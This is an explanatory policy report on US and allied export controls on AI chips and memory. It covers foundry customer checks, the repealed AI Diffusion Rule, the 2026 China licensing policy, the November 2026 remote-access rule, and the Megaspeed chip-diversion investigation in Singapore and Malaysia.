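BIS began with 33 approved designers, including Nvidia, AMD, Amazon, Microsoft, Meta, Tesla and Google's parent, Alphabet. Its 24 approved packaging companies included six from South Korea. An applicant for either list must disclose its owners and agree to inspections by American officials. BIS also considers whether the applicant can guard against the misuse of computing resources. Companies with a parent in China or another embargoed country cannot join either list.

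Authorized status is a temporary arrangement for designers based in Taiwan or in partner countries such as Japan, South Korea and most of Europe. They were supposed to apply for approval by April 2026, but BIS (2026) moved the deadline to December 31. An applicant keeps its authorized status for 180 days after applying, so a company that applies on the last day keeps it until the end of June 2027.

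The transistor tests replaced weaker 2023 guidance that foundries should be suspicious of chips with both HBM and more than 50 billion transistors. BIS concluded that smaller chips could also exceed the performance limits. A customer could also order dies just below the threshold and have another company join two of them in one package, so the new test adds up all the advanced dies in the finished package. For packages without HBM, the limit rises from 30 billion transistors to 35 billion in 2027 and 40 billion from 2029. The text gives no figure for 2028. In its *SIA Public Comment on January 16 IFR* (2025), the Semiconductor Industry Association, the American chipmakers' trade group, asked BIS questions about the foundry provisions.

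For authorized designers, the foundry must also complete a form with 21 yes-or-no questions. Some concern the company, such as whether it lacks a website, whether its phone number belongs to another country, or whether its managers overlap with those of a blacklisted firm. Others concern the order, such as whether the customer is overpaying or has named a freight forwarder as the final destination. If the foundry cannot explain a "yes", it must investigate before shipping.

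BIS expected the rule to produce 1,704 additional submissions taking 385 hours in total, or about 14 minutes each. That is enough time to catch a careless shell company, but probably not Sophgo, which had a website, engineers and a plausible reason to order chips. Sophgo's Chinese headquarters would now disqualify it from vouching for its own designs, however.

### What the November 2026 rule narrowed

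The 2025 rule still let an unknown chip designer get advanced chips without anyone examining the company. If the designer was neither approved nor authorized, an approved packaging company could attest to the chip's transistor count instead.

BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on November 19, mainly covers foreign data centers that rent computing power to Chinese companies. It also leaves fewer ways to rebut the presumption for designers in places that need an American licence to receive AI chips. These include China and, under the same rule, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil.

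According to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, the change affects only designers that are neither approved nor authorized. Whether a route is still open depends on where the designer or its ultimate parent is based. The South Korean newspaper ETNews reported that Washington had sharply cut back the route through approved packagers to stop Chinese firms from obtaining chips through shell companies in third countries.

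Nvidia can order as before, and so can a German start-up with authorized status. A Chinese buyer could still set up a front company in Munich or Taipei and claim authorized status. The foundry would then have to discover the Chinese parent through the form and its own inquiries.

### An order from an unknown company

Suppose a year-old company in Singapore asks TSMC for 50,000 processors. Each die measures 250 square millimeters and would be made on a process that can fit 140 million transistors per square millimeter.

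TSMC has to establish where the company and its parent are based. Singapore is not among the places whose designers can be authorized, and this company has not applied for approval, so its own datasheet carries no weight. TSMC must count the transistors, and BIS allows a quick estimate:

250 × 140 million = 35 billion

The result is over the limit of 30 billion. But the estimate assumes that the designer packed the die as tightly as the process allows, which designers rarely do. TSMC may use its design-checking software to count the transistors in the design file instead, and say it finds 22 billion. It then needs to know how many dies will go into each package:

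One die: 22 billion, below the limit

Two dies: 44 billion, above every limit in the rule

It also matters who does the packaging. If the customer sends the wafers to an unlisted firm in Malaysia, nobody BIS trusts can confirm that each package will hold only one die, so the presumption still applies. Under the 2025 rule, TSMC could have packaged the single-die version itself, or sent it to an approved packager in South Korea, and shipped it without an AI chip licence. Since November, a Singaporean designer has had fewer of these options, and would probably need a licence or a place on the approved list to use the Korean packager.

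TSMC could establish all of this without learning what the processors will compute. The form for authorized designers does include a question about whether the stated use fits the customer's business, but a company that says it makes AI servers would pass.

### Controls on memory

BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) introduced American controls on HBM itself in December 2024. Sending HBM to China requires a licence if the memory moves more than 2 gigabytes a second per square millimeter of its area. A stack of HBM2, a generation from 2016, moves about 256 gigabytes a second from about 92 square millimeters, or 2.8 per square millimeter, and HBM3 moves more than 7. The limit therefore covers every generation that an AI chip designer would want.

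The foreign direct product rule applies these controls to Samsung and SK Hynix too, but they have two large gaps. Memory already packaged with a processor falls under the rules for processors, so a Chinese company allowed to buy a weaker AI chip also gets the HBM inside it. Chinese buyers also had months of warning and stockpiled memory. In 2025 TechInsights found older Samsung and SK Hynix memory in Huawei's 910C.

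BIS has also tried to keep Chinese factories from making HBM themselves. In January 2025 it widened its definition of advanced memory, which it uses to determine which Chinese factories cannot receive American tools. The old definition relied on a theoretical industry roadmap and missed some memory that factories were making.

CNAS proposes limiting HBM sales to a list of approved chip designers. Only a handful of companies buy HBM as a separate part, so the list would be short. Checking customers would also be easier for a memory maker than for a foundry, because almost anyone who orders HBM is building an AI chip, while a foundry must work out whether an unfamiliar design is one.

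### Taiwan's own rules

Taiwan's International Trade Administration keeps a list of foreign organizations, and Taiwanese companies need its permission to supply them with sensitive technology. It added Huawei and SMIC in June 2025, eight months after TechInsights found the TSMC die. Until then, the main legal barrier to TSMC supplying Huawei was American law.

Taiwan also has a policy that TSMC's foreign plants should run processes two generations behind its best at home, which keeps the newest production on the island. In September 2025 Taiwan announced limits on chip exports to South Africa in a dispute over the status of its office there, then suspended them within days. These measures all control access to chips or the technology for making them. Neither Taiwan nor South Korea attaches conditions about AI models to chip sales.

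### From the designer to the developer

The American rule already contains much of what a safety requirement would need. Foundries have a legal duty to investigate customers and report to a regulator, and BIS can remove a designer from the approved list. But a foundry's customer is rarely the company that trains the model. TSMC records an order from Nvidia, which sells the same processor to hospitals, universities and frontier developers.

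Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta are exceptions, because they design AI chips and also train models. BIS could make their approval depend on testing those models. But a company could avoid the requirement by buying Nvidia's chips instead of designing its own, unless Nvidia had to impose the same terms on its buyers. Nvidia could do this because it knows its large customers, though some of them rent their chips to others. Enforcement would be the weak point, as with ASML's servicing, because removing Nvidia from the approved list would halt most of the industry. The threat of removal would be more credible against a smaller designer.

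Taiwan could enforce more at little immediate cost. Chinese customers brought in about 11 percent of TSMC's revenue in 2024, and while the shortage lasts, TSMC can sell a rejected customer's capacity to someone else. Stricter checks would also protect TSMC from another Huawei case and the fines that could follow.

The longer-term risk is losing customers' trust. BIS acknowledges that a foundry's contracts may forbid it from analyzing a customer's design files. Designers might object even more if TSMC had to ask about their buyers' models. If Taiwan alone imposed such a duty, designers would have a reason to move to Samsung or Intel when those companies had spare capacity. The American rule avoids this problem because it covers all three foundries.

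South Korea has more to lose than Taiwan. Samsung's foundry needs the customers that TSMC cannot serve, many of them small or new companies that a stricter check would delay or turn away. ETNews reported fears that the November rule would hurt both Samsung's foundry and Korean packaging firms. Samsung and SK Hynix also run large memory factories in China. They need American permission to bring in tools and Chinese permission to operate, so either government could punish them for a rule it disliked.

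South Korea, though, is in a stronger position to enforce a rule on HBM by itself than Taiwan is to enforce any rule by itself. Its two HBM makers hold almost four-fifths of the market. If Seoul required every HBM buyer to sell only to developers that met a safety standard, a chip designer that refused would have to turn to Micron, which cannot meet existing demand.

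## The AI Diffusion Rule: security conditions on chips worldwide

In January 2025, the month it made foundries check their customers, BIS issued the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. This much broader rule required an American licence to send advanced AI chips anywhere in the world. Large buyers could avoid most of the licensing if they limited where they built data centers and met strict security standards. No other American rule has come as close to using chips to control how data centers operate abroad, but BIS never enforced it and formally repealed it in November 2026.

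In the rule's preamble, reproduced in FR Tracker's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), BIS said it expected stronger models to help non-experts make chemical and biological weapons, and to support cyberattacks and mass surveillance. It also expected large economic benefits if trusted companies ran the same models under secure conditions. BIS therefore wanted to let chips spread abroad but reserve the largest clusters for operators it had vetted.

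### Three groups of countries

The allied group was the United States and 18 partners. According to Trade Compliance Resource Hub, a trade law site, the partners were ten European Union members plus Britain, Norway, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. Companies based in the allied group could buy chips without a licence after signing a one-time certificate. The restricted group consisted of China, Russia, Iran and other countries under an American arms embargo, and BIS would normally refuse licences for exports to them. All other countries, including Poland, Switzerland, India and Brazil, fell into a middle group.

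The restrictions on a buyer depended as much on its parent company's home country as on its own location. A Chinese-owned data center in Germany counted as restricted, and a Brazilian-owned one there needed a licence that a German-owned one did not.

The regulatory text, in AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), set a cap of 790 million TPP on each middle-group country for 2025 through 2027:

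790,000,000 ÷ 16,000 ≈ 49,000 H100s

BIS would normally approve licences up to the cap and refuse them beyond it. A government that promised to protect the chips could get up to double the cap. Although the cap was small for a national economy, it was large for a single training run, since 49,000 H100s running at 40 percent of top speed would perform 10²⁶ operations in about two months.

A buyer could receive up to 26.9 million TPP a year, or about 1,700 H100s, without a licence if it certified that it would not pass the chips to a prohibited user. All purchases by companies with the same parent counted together towards this limit. The White House argued that this exception would cover most orders from universities, hospitals and research groups.

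The exception was also the easiest part of the rule to abuse. The limit reset each January, so a buyer could buy 1,700 chips in December and 1,700 more a few weeks later. Ten front companies with no visible connection to one another could buy 17,000 in a year. None of these chips would count toward the national cap, which covered only licensed exports. The AI developer Anthropic, which supported the rule, asked BIS to lower the limit for this reason.

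### What approved operators had to accept

A company that wanted more chips could apply to become a "validated end user", an operator that BIS had approved in advance. Companies from the allied group could apply for universal status, which covered data centers anywhere outside the restricted group. Companies from the middle group could apply for national status, which covered one country at a time.

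| | Universal operator | National operator |
|---|---|---|
| Limit on computing power | At most 25% of the company's total outside the allied group, and 7% in any one country there | About 40,000 H100s per country in early 2025, rising to about 316,000 in 2027 |
| Extra condition | American companies had to keep at least half their total in the United States | The operator had to give BIS a list of its customers |
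| Notice of new sites | 180 days before chips shipped to a new data center | A separate approval for each country |

Chips sent to approved operators did not count toward the national cap. BIS's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) gave the example of a hypothetical "company ABC", whose licensed chips counted toward the host country's cap until it was approved and received its own allocation. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025) explained that BIS had set the limits for national operators one generation behind what it thought the most advanced models would need.

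In return, operators had to meet FedRAMP High, the American government's standard for cloud services that hold its most sensitive unclassified data. An accredited auditor had to certify compliance every year. Server rooms could not have windows, and the site needed either round-the-clock patrols or an alarm system with a 15-minute response. Operators had to vet staff who entered unescorted, plan for an attempt to seize the chips, and report any theft in transit within 30 days. They also had to stop depending on Chinese AI chips and advanced networking equipment.

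BIS wanted national operators to show that chips had not left the country, and suggested measuring how quickly the chips replied to a signal from a nearby secure server. Light travels about 200 kilometers through optical fiber in a millisecond. A chip that replies within two milliseconds must therefore be within about 200 kilometers of the server, since the signal travels both ways.

The most technical standard concerned the weights, the trained parameters of a model. Operators had to limit how fast data could leave any system that touched the weights of the strongest closed models. If a thief could copy the weights through a channel in six months or less, the operator had to restrict that channel to a narrow, well-defined use, such as answering users' questions. For a model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, the calculation is:

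10¹² bytes ÷ 15.8 million seconds ≈ 63,000 bytes a second

A person reading a chatbot's answer receives perhaps 200 bytes a second, so a service with about 300 simultaneous users would reach that rate. Most commercial services would therefore have needed the restricted kind of channel.

### The control on model weights

BIS also controlled exports of model weights for the first time. The control covered closed models (those whose developers keep the weights private) trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. BIS would normally refuse to let companies from outside the allied group obtain the weights. An allied company could store them in a middle-group country if the data center met the cybersecurity and staffing standards. Companies could still sell access to the models over the internet, since customers never receive the weights.

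Open-weight models were exempt, and they also raised the threshold for closed ones. A closed model was exempt if its training had used less computation than a developer would need to match the best open-weight model. If matching that model took 3 × 10²⁶ operations, a closed model trained with 2 × 10²⁶ would be exempt. BIS saw little point in controlling the weights of a closed model when anyone could download an equally capable one.

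To reach models trained abroad, BIS extended the foreign direct product rule, treating the data center as a factory and the model as its product. If a French company trained a large closed model in Norway on Nvidia chips, the weights came under American law. The company could keep a copy in its own secure data center in Brazil, but it would need an American licence to give the weights to a Brazilian company, which BIS would normally refuse.

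Approved operators also could not train such a model outside the allied group, or rent out chips anywhere for a middle-group company to train one. They could fine-tune an existing model, as long as this used no more than a quarter of the original training computation.

### A cluster in Poland

Suppose an American cloud company owns 930,000 H100s, most of them in the United States and none in the middle group. It wants to install 100,000 more in Poland. As an approved universal operator, it must first check the country limit:

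100,000 ÷ 1,030,000 = 9.7 percent, above the limit of 7 percent

70,000 ÷ 1,000,000 = 7 percent

It may therefore install 70,000 chips in Poland. It may install another 180,000 elsewhere in the middle group before it reaches 25 percent of a total of one million, though it would have to spread them over several countries. The limits also count the chips of parent companies and subsidiaries, so the company could not get around them by setting up a Polish subsidiary.

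To gain approval, the company must show a record of secure operation or a credible plan for it. It must disclose dealings with Chinese companies, report significant Chinese shareholders, and certify that it will meet the security standards. If another firm runs the chips, that firm needs universal status as well. BIS aims to decide within 30 days. The company must then tell BIS the address 180 days before the first chips ship, and report twice a year how many chips it has at each site. BIS can inspect its records and facilities.

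If the application fails, the company can still ask for an ordinary licence, but its chips would then count toward Poland's cap of 49,000 H100s, which it would share with every other buyer without approved status. If the company gained approval and installed all 100,000 anyway, BIS could revoke its status in Poland or worldwide, refuse further licences and impose penalties. Worldwide revocation would harm a cloud company's business, because its next shipment to any middle-group country would need a licence under that country's cap.

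### Objections and replies

European officials feared losing access to chips they needed, according to Morrison Foerster. Seventeen of the EU's 27 members were outside the allied group, so the rule divided a single market in which goods normally move freely. Two members of the European Commission responded that the EU was an economic opportunity for the United States and not a security risk.

The caps were less severe than they looked because approved operators had separate allocations. A Polish national operator could have held more than six times Poland's cap by 2027, but it would have needed U.S. approval and, usually, an agreement between the two governments. Polish officials could reasonably resent a procedure that Germany did not face.

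Nvidia called the rule misguided, and Oracle warned that it would hand the cloud market to Chinese competitors. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, argued in February 2025 that countries placed in the middle group would look elsewhere for AI infrastructure. Supporters replied that those countries had no comparable supplier. That argument is strong in the short run, since Huawei produces far less AI computing power than Nvidia, but weaker over a decade, because a country planning power plants and data centers has to consider who will supply it in the 2030s.

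Anthropic argued in April 2025 that the controls would protect the American lead and make smuggling harder. It also wanted more enforcement money for BIS. BIS would have needed it, because the rule depended on checking thousands of certificates and half-yearly reports from data centers on several continents.

### Eighteen months on the books without enforcement

On May 13, 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that BIS would not enforce the rule and would replace it. According to Kharon, a firm that researches sanctions risks, BIS cited the burden on American companies and the damage done to relations with dozens of countries by giving them "second-tier status". BIS also issued three guidance documents focused on China. One listed 11 warning signs that a buyer might be diverting chips. In another, BIS warned that even storing or servicing Huawei's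 Ascend chips could break American law.

Morrison Foerster's *AI Diffusion Rule Out but BIS Increases Compliance Obligations for Companies* (2025) noted that the decision opened the way to AI partnerships with countries the rule would have limited, and Washington announced large deals with Gulf states within days. But the rule stayed in the Code of Federal Regulations. At Senator Elizabeth Warren's request, the Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive branch for Congress, examined the announcement. It concluded that the order not to enforce the rule was itself a rule under the Congressional Review Act, according to the law firm Pillsbury. BIS had not made the submission to Congress that the act requires.

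BIS sent a replacement rule to the White House for review on February 26, 2026, and withdrew it about two weeks later, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026). In mid-2026, the law firm Miller & Chevalier (2026) reported that the AI Diffusion Rule was still neither enforced nor repealed.

The delay left some exporters unsure for a year whether an older control still applied. Since November 2023, they had needed a licence to send advanced chips to Chinese-owned companies anywhere, such as a Chinese firm's subsidiary in Singapore, but the Diffusion Rule had rewritten those provisions. On May 31, 2026, BIS confirmed that the licence requirement still applied, Baker McKenzie (2026) reported.

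The November 2026 rule ended the uncertainty. According to *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)*, an investment newsletter (Gayed, 2026), BIS removed the worldwide licence requirement, the national caps, the small-order exception, and the control on model weights, including the foreign direct product rule for models. It also removed the approved-operator program for data centers, so the security standards no longer bound anyone.

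According to Morrison Foerster, two parts of the rule survived. One is an exception that lets private companies outside the restricted group receive chips without a licence to develop, manufacture or store them, as long as the chips are not ultimately meant for the restricted group. The other is the worldwide reach of the foreign direct product rule for chips. An AI chip made in Taiwan with American technology remains under American law wherever it is going, even if it currently needs no licence. A later administration would therefore already have the legal authority to restore conditions on chips for Poland or India.

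Many countries, including the Gulf states and Vietnam, still require licences, and BIS added five more in November, including Singapore and Malaysia. American-owned companies in those five are exempt if the exporter files reports. The first reports are due on December 1.

### The January 2026 policy on China

By then BIS had loosened its policy toward China itself. Until January 2026 it normally refused licences for advanced AI chips sent there. It then began reviewing applications case by case for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second (Federal Register, 2026). Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X meet both limits, while Nvidia's newer chips exceed them.

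The policy covers only chips shipped from the United States. Most are made in Taiwan, so they must first enter the United States, where importers pay a 25 percent tariff, which is how the government collects the share of revenue that President Trump announced in December 2025, according to Baker McKenzie. BIS still normally refuses to license direct shipments from Taiwan to China or sales to Chinese companies' data centers in other countries.

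For the more favorable review, an exporter has to show BIS that the sale meets conditions on testing, volume and customers.

A sample from each shipment must be tested in the United States by an independent American laboratory with no financial stake in the sale. The laboratory measures processing power, memory and the speed of connections between chips. The tests can catch an exporter who ships a faster chip than the licence allows, but they do not examine the models that will run on it.

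The volume limit is half of what American customers have bought of the same chip since its launch, measured in TPP. If Americans had bought a million H200s, which have about the same TPP as H100s, China could receive 500,000:

500,000 × 16,000 = 8 billion TPP

That is ten times what Poland could have licensed in three years under the Diffusion Rule. The limit applies to each chip model separately, so AMD's sales do not reduce Nvidia's allowance. It also grows as American purchases grow, so it mainly keeps American buyers ahead in the supply of each chip.

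The exporter must also explain how the Chinese buyer will screen its customers and protect the site. It must list the remote users it expects from China and seven other countries. No military or weapons user may have access to the chips. If the buyer rents out computing power, the exporter must verify that the buyer and its customers will not share model weights trained on the chips with anyone not named in the licence application, unless BIS agrees. Many Chinese developers publish their weights, and taken literally, that clause could stop those that rent the chips from doing so.

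These promises are hard to check. The policy names no security standard comparable to FedRAMP High and does not require yearly audits. American officials also need the Chinese government's cooperation to inspect a site in China. The exporter has to rely on what the buyer says, and the buyer may be under pressure from its own government to give the army access.

### Theft, diversion and how a model behaves

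| Condition | Diffusion Rule, for approved operators | China policy of 2026 | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volume | Shares of the company's total, or a fixed allocation | Half of American purchases of the same chip | Keeping most computing power in the United States and allied countries |
| Chip counts and location | Reports twice a year, inspections, location checks for national operators | None after delivery | Diversion |
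| Site and staff security | Detailed standards with yearly audits | A description of the site | Theft of chips and weights |
| Customer checks | Customer lists for national operators, limits on renting chips for training | Screening procedures and a list of remote users | Diversion |
| Trained weights | Secure storage and limits on data leaving the system | No transfer to undisclosed users | Theft and diversion |
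| Prohibited uses | Military use by restricted countries, censorship, unlawful surveillance | Military and weapons use | Misuse by the customer |
| Tests of the model | None | None | |

The Diffusion Rule offered better protection against theft, largely because outside auditors would have checked whether the standards were met. Its protection against diversion was uneven. A large operator had to account for its chips site by site, while a buyer of 1,700 chips only had to sign a statement. The China policy protects against mislabeled chips but gives BIS few ways to find out where a correctly labeled chip goes after delivery.

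Neither rule concerned how a model behaves. The Diffusion Rule's ban on censorship and unlawful surveillance came closest, but it governed what customers did with the chips. A developer could train a model in Texas and publish its weights without ever testing whether it could help someone make nerve agents. This would break none of the conditions, since the standards for operators expressly exempted intentional publication. BIS justified the rule partly by the danger that models could help people make weapons, but it addressed that danger only by controlling who could hold the chips and the weights.

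BIS could have added a safety requirement to the operator program with little redesign, because it already required operators to follow certain rules across their whole corporate group, including rules on where they trained the largest models. It could have barred operators from training or hosting any model above 10²⁶ operations until an independent laboratory had tested it for dangerous capabilities. A cloud company that wanted a cluster in Poland would then have had to meet the requirement in Texas too. Revoking one company's status would not have harmed other chip buyers, so the threat would have been more believable than a threat to stop servicing TSMC's machines.

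The requirement would have missed any developer whose cloud provider had no plans in the middle group of countries. A company could buy chips for a data center in Texas without exporting anything, and most of the world's AI computing power is in the United States. To cover those chips, Congress would have to pass a law on domestic sales or on the models.

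## Megaspeed and the data centers of Singapore and Malaysia

Singapore and Malaysia were in the middle group of countries whose chip imports the AI Diffusion Rule would have capped. Because BIS never enforced the caps, exporters could send tens of thousands of Nvidia's best chips to either country without a licence. Chinese companies could not freely import those chips, but they could use them in data centers a few hours' flight from Shenzhen. Washington restricted this use in November 2026, days after a scandal over Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company that American officials suspect of diverting chips to China.

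### Why the data centers went to Singapore and Johor

Singapore has little land and no cheap energy of its own. It does have many of the undersea cables that connect Asia to the rest of the world, reliable courts, and the regional offices of banks and technology companies, so cloud companies made it their Southeast Asian hub. By 2020 data centers used about 7 percent of the country's electricity. The government stopped approving new ones in 2019, and in 2022 it invited companies to compete for a small allocation. It awarded about 80 megawatts to four applicants in 2023, partly on the basis of energy efficiency. An H100 needs roughly 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and the cooling:

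80,000 kilowatts ÷ 1.4 ≈ 57,000 H100s

Operators who wanted more capacity turned to Johor, the southernmost state of mainland Malaysia, just across the strait. Johor had land, cheaper electricity and tax incentives, and a signal could travel from there to Singapore and back in well under a millisecond. Malaysia was also on good terms with both the United States and China, so companies from both countries built there. Nvidia and the Malaysian company YTL announced an AI data center in Johor in December 2023, and the Chinese operator GDS opened a campus there. Because of Singapore's limit on electricity, construction had moved a few kilometers north, but the operators kept their customers.

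Customers in Singapore accounted for about 18 percent of Nvidia's revenue in the year to January 2025, but Nvidia shipped less than 2 percent of its sales by value there. Companies place orders through their Singapore offices and take delivery elsewhere, so the billing address is weak evidence of where a chip will run.

### Smuggling, subsidiaries and rented computing time

A smuggler buys servers through a company in a country where chips need no licence, names a false final user, and ships the servers on to China. The servers may be resold several times before they arrive, with new documents at each sale. This breaks American law, and often local law as well, because someone has lied to the supplier or to customs. The Department of Justice (2026) reported in November that the Trump administration had charged 17 people in six investigations over allegedly smuggled semiconductors worth billions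 of dollars.

A Chinese company can also set up a subsidiary in Singapore to buy chips and install them in Johor. The chips never enter China, and the buyer is formally a Singaporean firm. Such sales need a licence, but some exporters were unsure of that in the year after BIS announced that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule. BIS confirmed the requirement in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), which let legitimate data centers keep using the chips they already had. NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms* reports that it is unclear how many chips Chinese firms' foreign units bought during that year.

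The easiest method was to rent remote access, which means using chips in another country's data center over the network without importing them. Export law traditionally governs the movement of goods, software and technology, and a processor in Johor does not move when an engineer in Beijing logs in. BIS concluded in January 2009 that providing computing capacity was not subject to its export regulations and repeated that view in 2014, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, a 2026 alert from the law firm Wiley.

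Chinese companies used the opening early. CSIS's *Insight into the U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Update* described how iFlyTek, a speech-recognition company on the American Entity List, rented access to Nvidia A100 chips through third parties. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* called renting a path of least resistance for firms that could not import chips. Renting also gave them better hardware, because a data center in Malaysia could buy Nvidia chips newer than the H200 and rent them out.

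Lawyers and officials disagreed about how far the 2009 opinion went. BIS warned in 2025 that supplying computing power to train models for Chinese companies could require a licence under its older rules on weapons and military uses. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would give the Commerce Department explicit power over remote access, according to Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs*. Two Republicans and two Democrats sponsored the Senate version, the legal site Mondaq reported.

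### The Megaspeed investigations

Megaspeed rents out computing power and has subsidiaries in Malaysia and Indonesia. It bought more than $4.8 billion worth of Nvidia chips over two years, according to press reports cited in Evertiq's *US confirms criminal export control investigation into Megaspeed* (2026). At an assumed $40,000 per chip, including its share of the server:

$4.8 billion ÷ $40,000 = 120,000 chips

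That would be more than twice the 49,000 H100s that the Diffusion Rule would have let exporters ship under license to one middle-group country over three years.

The Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed in 2024, after monitoring for diverted chips turned up suspicious activity. In May 2025 it asked Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed, and in June Nvidia put the company on its "no sell" list. That month BIS agents and Singaporean officers inspected Megaspeed in person and interviewed its chief executive, Alice Huang. The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation.

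Singapore's police and customs had begun their own inquiry in February 2025. They suspected Megaspeed and several other companies of making false declarations when buying servers, which had passed through Singapore to Malaysia and possibly onward. Singapore does not consider itself obliged to enforce another country's unilateral export controls, but its police can pursue someone who deceived a supplier, even if the American rule behind the deception has no force there.

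In February 2026 the Singaporean police found insufficient evidence that Alice Huang had committed an offence. But they concluded that she had knowingly given them inaccurate information to play down her role at Megaspeed, and they warned her and barred her from returning to Singapore. Earlier in 2026, Indonesian officials raided Megaspeed's Indonesian subsidiary in an inquiry the FBI had requested. They found server racks without processors, according to *Singapore defends status as a ‘trusted business hub’* (Ang, 2026).

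Malaysia's trade ministry denied having "cleared" Megaspeed or its Malaysian subsidiary, Speedmatrix. Customs officers were checking whether the companies had lawfully re-exported any chips, according to Malaysiakini's *Miti* (2026).

Nobody has publicly established that Megaspeed's chips reached China. Ang reports an allegation that the company funneled more than $7.5 billion of Nvidia shipments to Chinese firms. That figure is much larger than Evertiq's, and neither government has confirmed it. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing and has hired an American law firm to inventory all its processors. As of November 11, there were no reported charges against Nvidia or Megaspeed, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Commerce Pauses Megaspeed Inquiry After Justice Department Request* (2026).

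The racks could be empty because someone sent the chips to China, because the chips were never delivered, or because Megaspeed moved them to another of its sites. An inventory that checked serial numbers against Nvidia's sales records could help settle the question.

Even a complete inventory of the chips would not settle whether anyone broke the law. If the chips are in China, someone probably smuggled them. If they are in Johor and a Chinese company ultimately owns the buyer, the exporter needed a licence. But if an independent Singaporean company kept the chips in Johor and rented them to Alibaba, it may have broken no law. Garekar (2026) wrote in *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports* that before the November rule it was not illegal for these data centers to serve Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent. The law firm Morrison Foerster notes that BIS now makes "significant but contestable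 assertions" about whether such past arrangements were legal.

The investigators also depend on each other, because Nvidia's sales records are in California, the import declarations are in Singapore and the racks are in Malaysia and Indonesia. The American government emphasized the joint inspection in its statement, but Singapore's home affairs ministry complained that, despite repeated requests, the Justice Department and the FBI had done little to help, especially with Super Micro, an American server maker that is part of the same wider investigation. The two governments have since agreed to keep talking, according to The Straits Times' *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024* (2026).

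Megaspeed was still building sixteen months after Nvidia stopped selling to it. In October 2026, a photographer found a large Megaspeed data center under construction in Kota Tinggi, in Johor.

### The rule of November 19, 2026

BIS's remote access rule requires a licence to send advanced AI chips, or servers containing them, to a data center outside the United States if the supplier knows that the data center gives, or plans to give, more than 12 million TPP of computing power to companies from China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. A company counts as Chinese if its headquarters or its ultimate parent's headquarters are in China, so a Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore also counts.

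12,000,000 ÷ 16,000 = 750 H100s

With a newer chip such as Nvidia's B200, which scores about 36,000, the threshold is about 333 chips. A cluster of 750 H100s running at 40 percent of top speed performs 3 × 10¹⁷ operations a second:

10²⁵ ÷ (3 × 10¹⁷) = 33 million seconds, or about 13 months

A Chinese developer just under the threshold would therefore need more than a year to reach the European FLOP threshold, but could repeat the training run of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, in about 12 days. The rule allows research and small models but would severely slow a frontier developer.

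BIS adds up computing power across linked data centers to stop operators from dividing a customer among several buildings. Data centers are linked if they share resources and balance work as a single system, even if their only connection is digital. If a Chinese company rents 700 H100s in Johor and 100 at a linked site in Singapore, the total is 12.8 million TPP and the supplier needs a licence for further shipments.

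Under BIS rules, a supplier "knows" a fact if it is aware of a high probability that the fact is true, and it cannot avoid this by deliberately not asking. BIS expects suppliers to collect the data center's checks on who owns its customers. If the operator cannot or will not provide them, BIS presumes that the supplier knew about the Chinese customers unless the supplier resolves the doubt (Robinson 2026, *Commerce makes overseas data centers answer for who rents their advanced chips*).

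The rule also covers intermediaries. A data center might rent to a Singaporean company that trains a model for a Chinese company, helps it train one, or supplies it with models. If the supplier of the computing power knows about the arrangement, the rule treats that power as going to the Chinese company.

One exemption covers commercial recommender systems, which choose the videos or products that users of an app see. BIS considers them less dangerous than other AI systems. The exemption matters to companies such as ByteDance, but it is hard to police because the chips that rank videos can also train a language model, and a customer's name and chip count would not reveal that the customer had switched to training one.

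| Customer of a data center in Johor | Computing power rented | Does the customer trigger a licence? |
|---|---|---|
| Beijing developer, one site | 700 H100s (11.2 million TPP) | No |
| The same developer, with a linked site in Singapore | 800 H100s (12.8 million TPP) | Yes |
| Singaporean subsidiary of a Beijing developer | 2,000 H100s (32 million TPP) | Yes |
| Singaporean company training a model for a Beijing developer | 2,000 H100s (32 million TPP) | Yes |
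| Chinese social media company, for recommendations only | 5,000 H100s (80 million TPP) | No |
| Singaporean developer with no Chinese connection | 10,000 H100s (160 million TPP) | No |

BIS attached the licence requirement to the hardware, which it already controls, and did not declare remote access itself to be an export. A data center that takes on a large Chinese customer after receiving its chips also needs a licence, because BIS treats the change of use as a new transfer. BIS reviews applications case by case and has not announced a general policy of refusal.

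Data centers that already served such customers have until February 17, 2027, 90 days from November 19, to obtain a licence. Those that continue without one may "face future export restrictions". That gives operators that plan to replace their processors every few years good reason to comply, but operators satisfied with their present chips have less to lose unless BIS puts them on the Entity List.

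The rule also leaves two gaps. A developer that rented 700 H100s from each of ten unrelated operators would have 7,000 without crossing the threshold with any of them. Training one large model across them would be difficult because the processors must constantly exchange data, but the developer could run finished models or many small experiments. The requirement also applies only to chips sent abroad, so a Chinese company could still rent processors in Virginia. The Remote Access Security Act is meant to cover that case.

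### Licences for five countries

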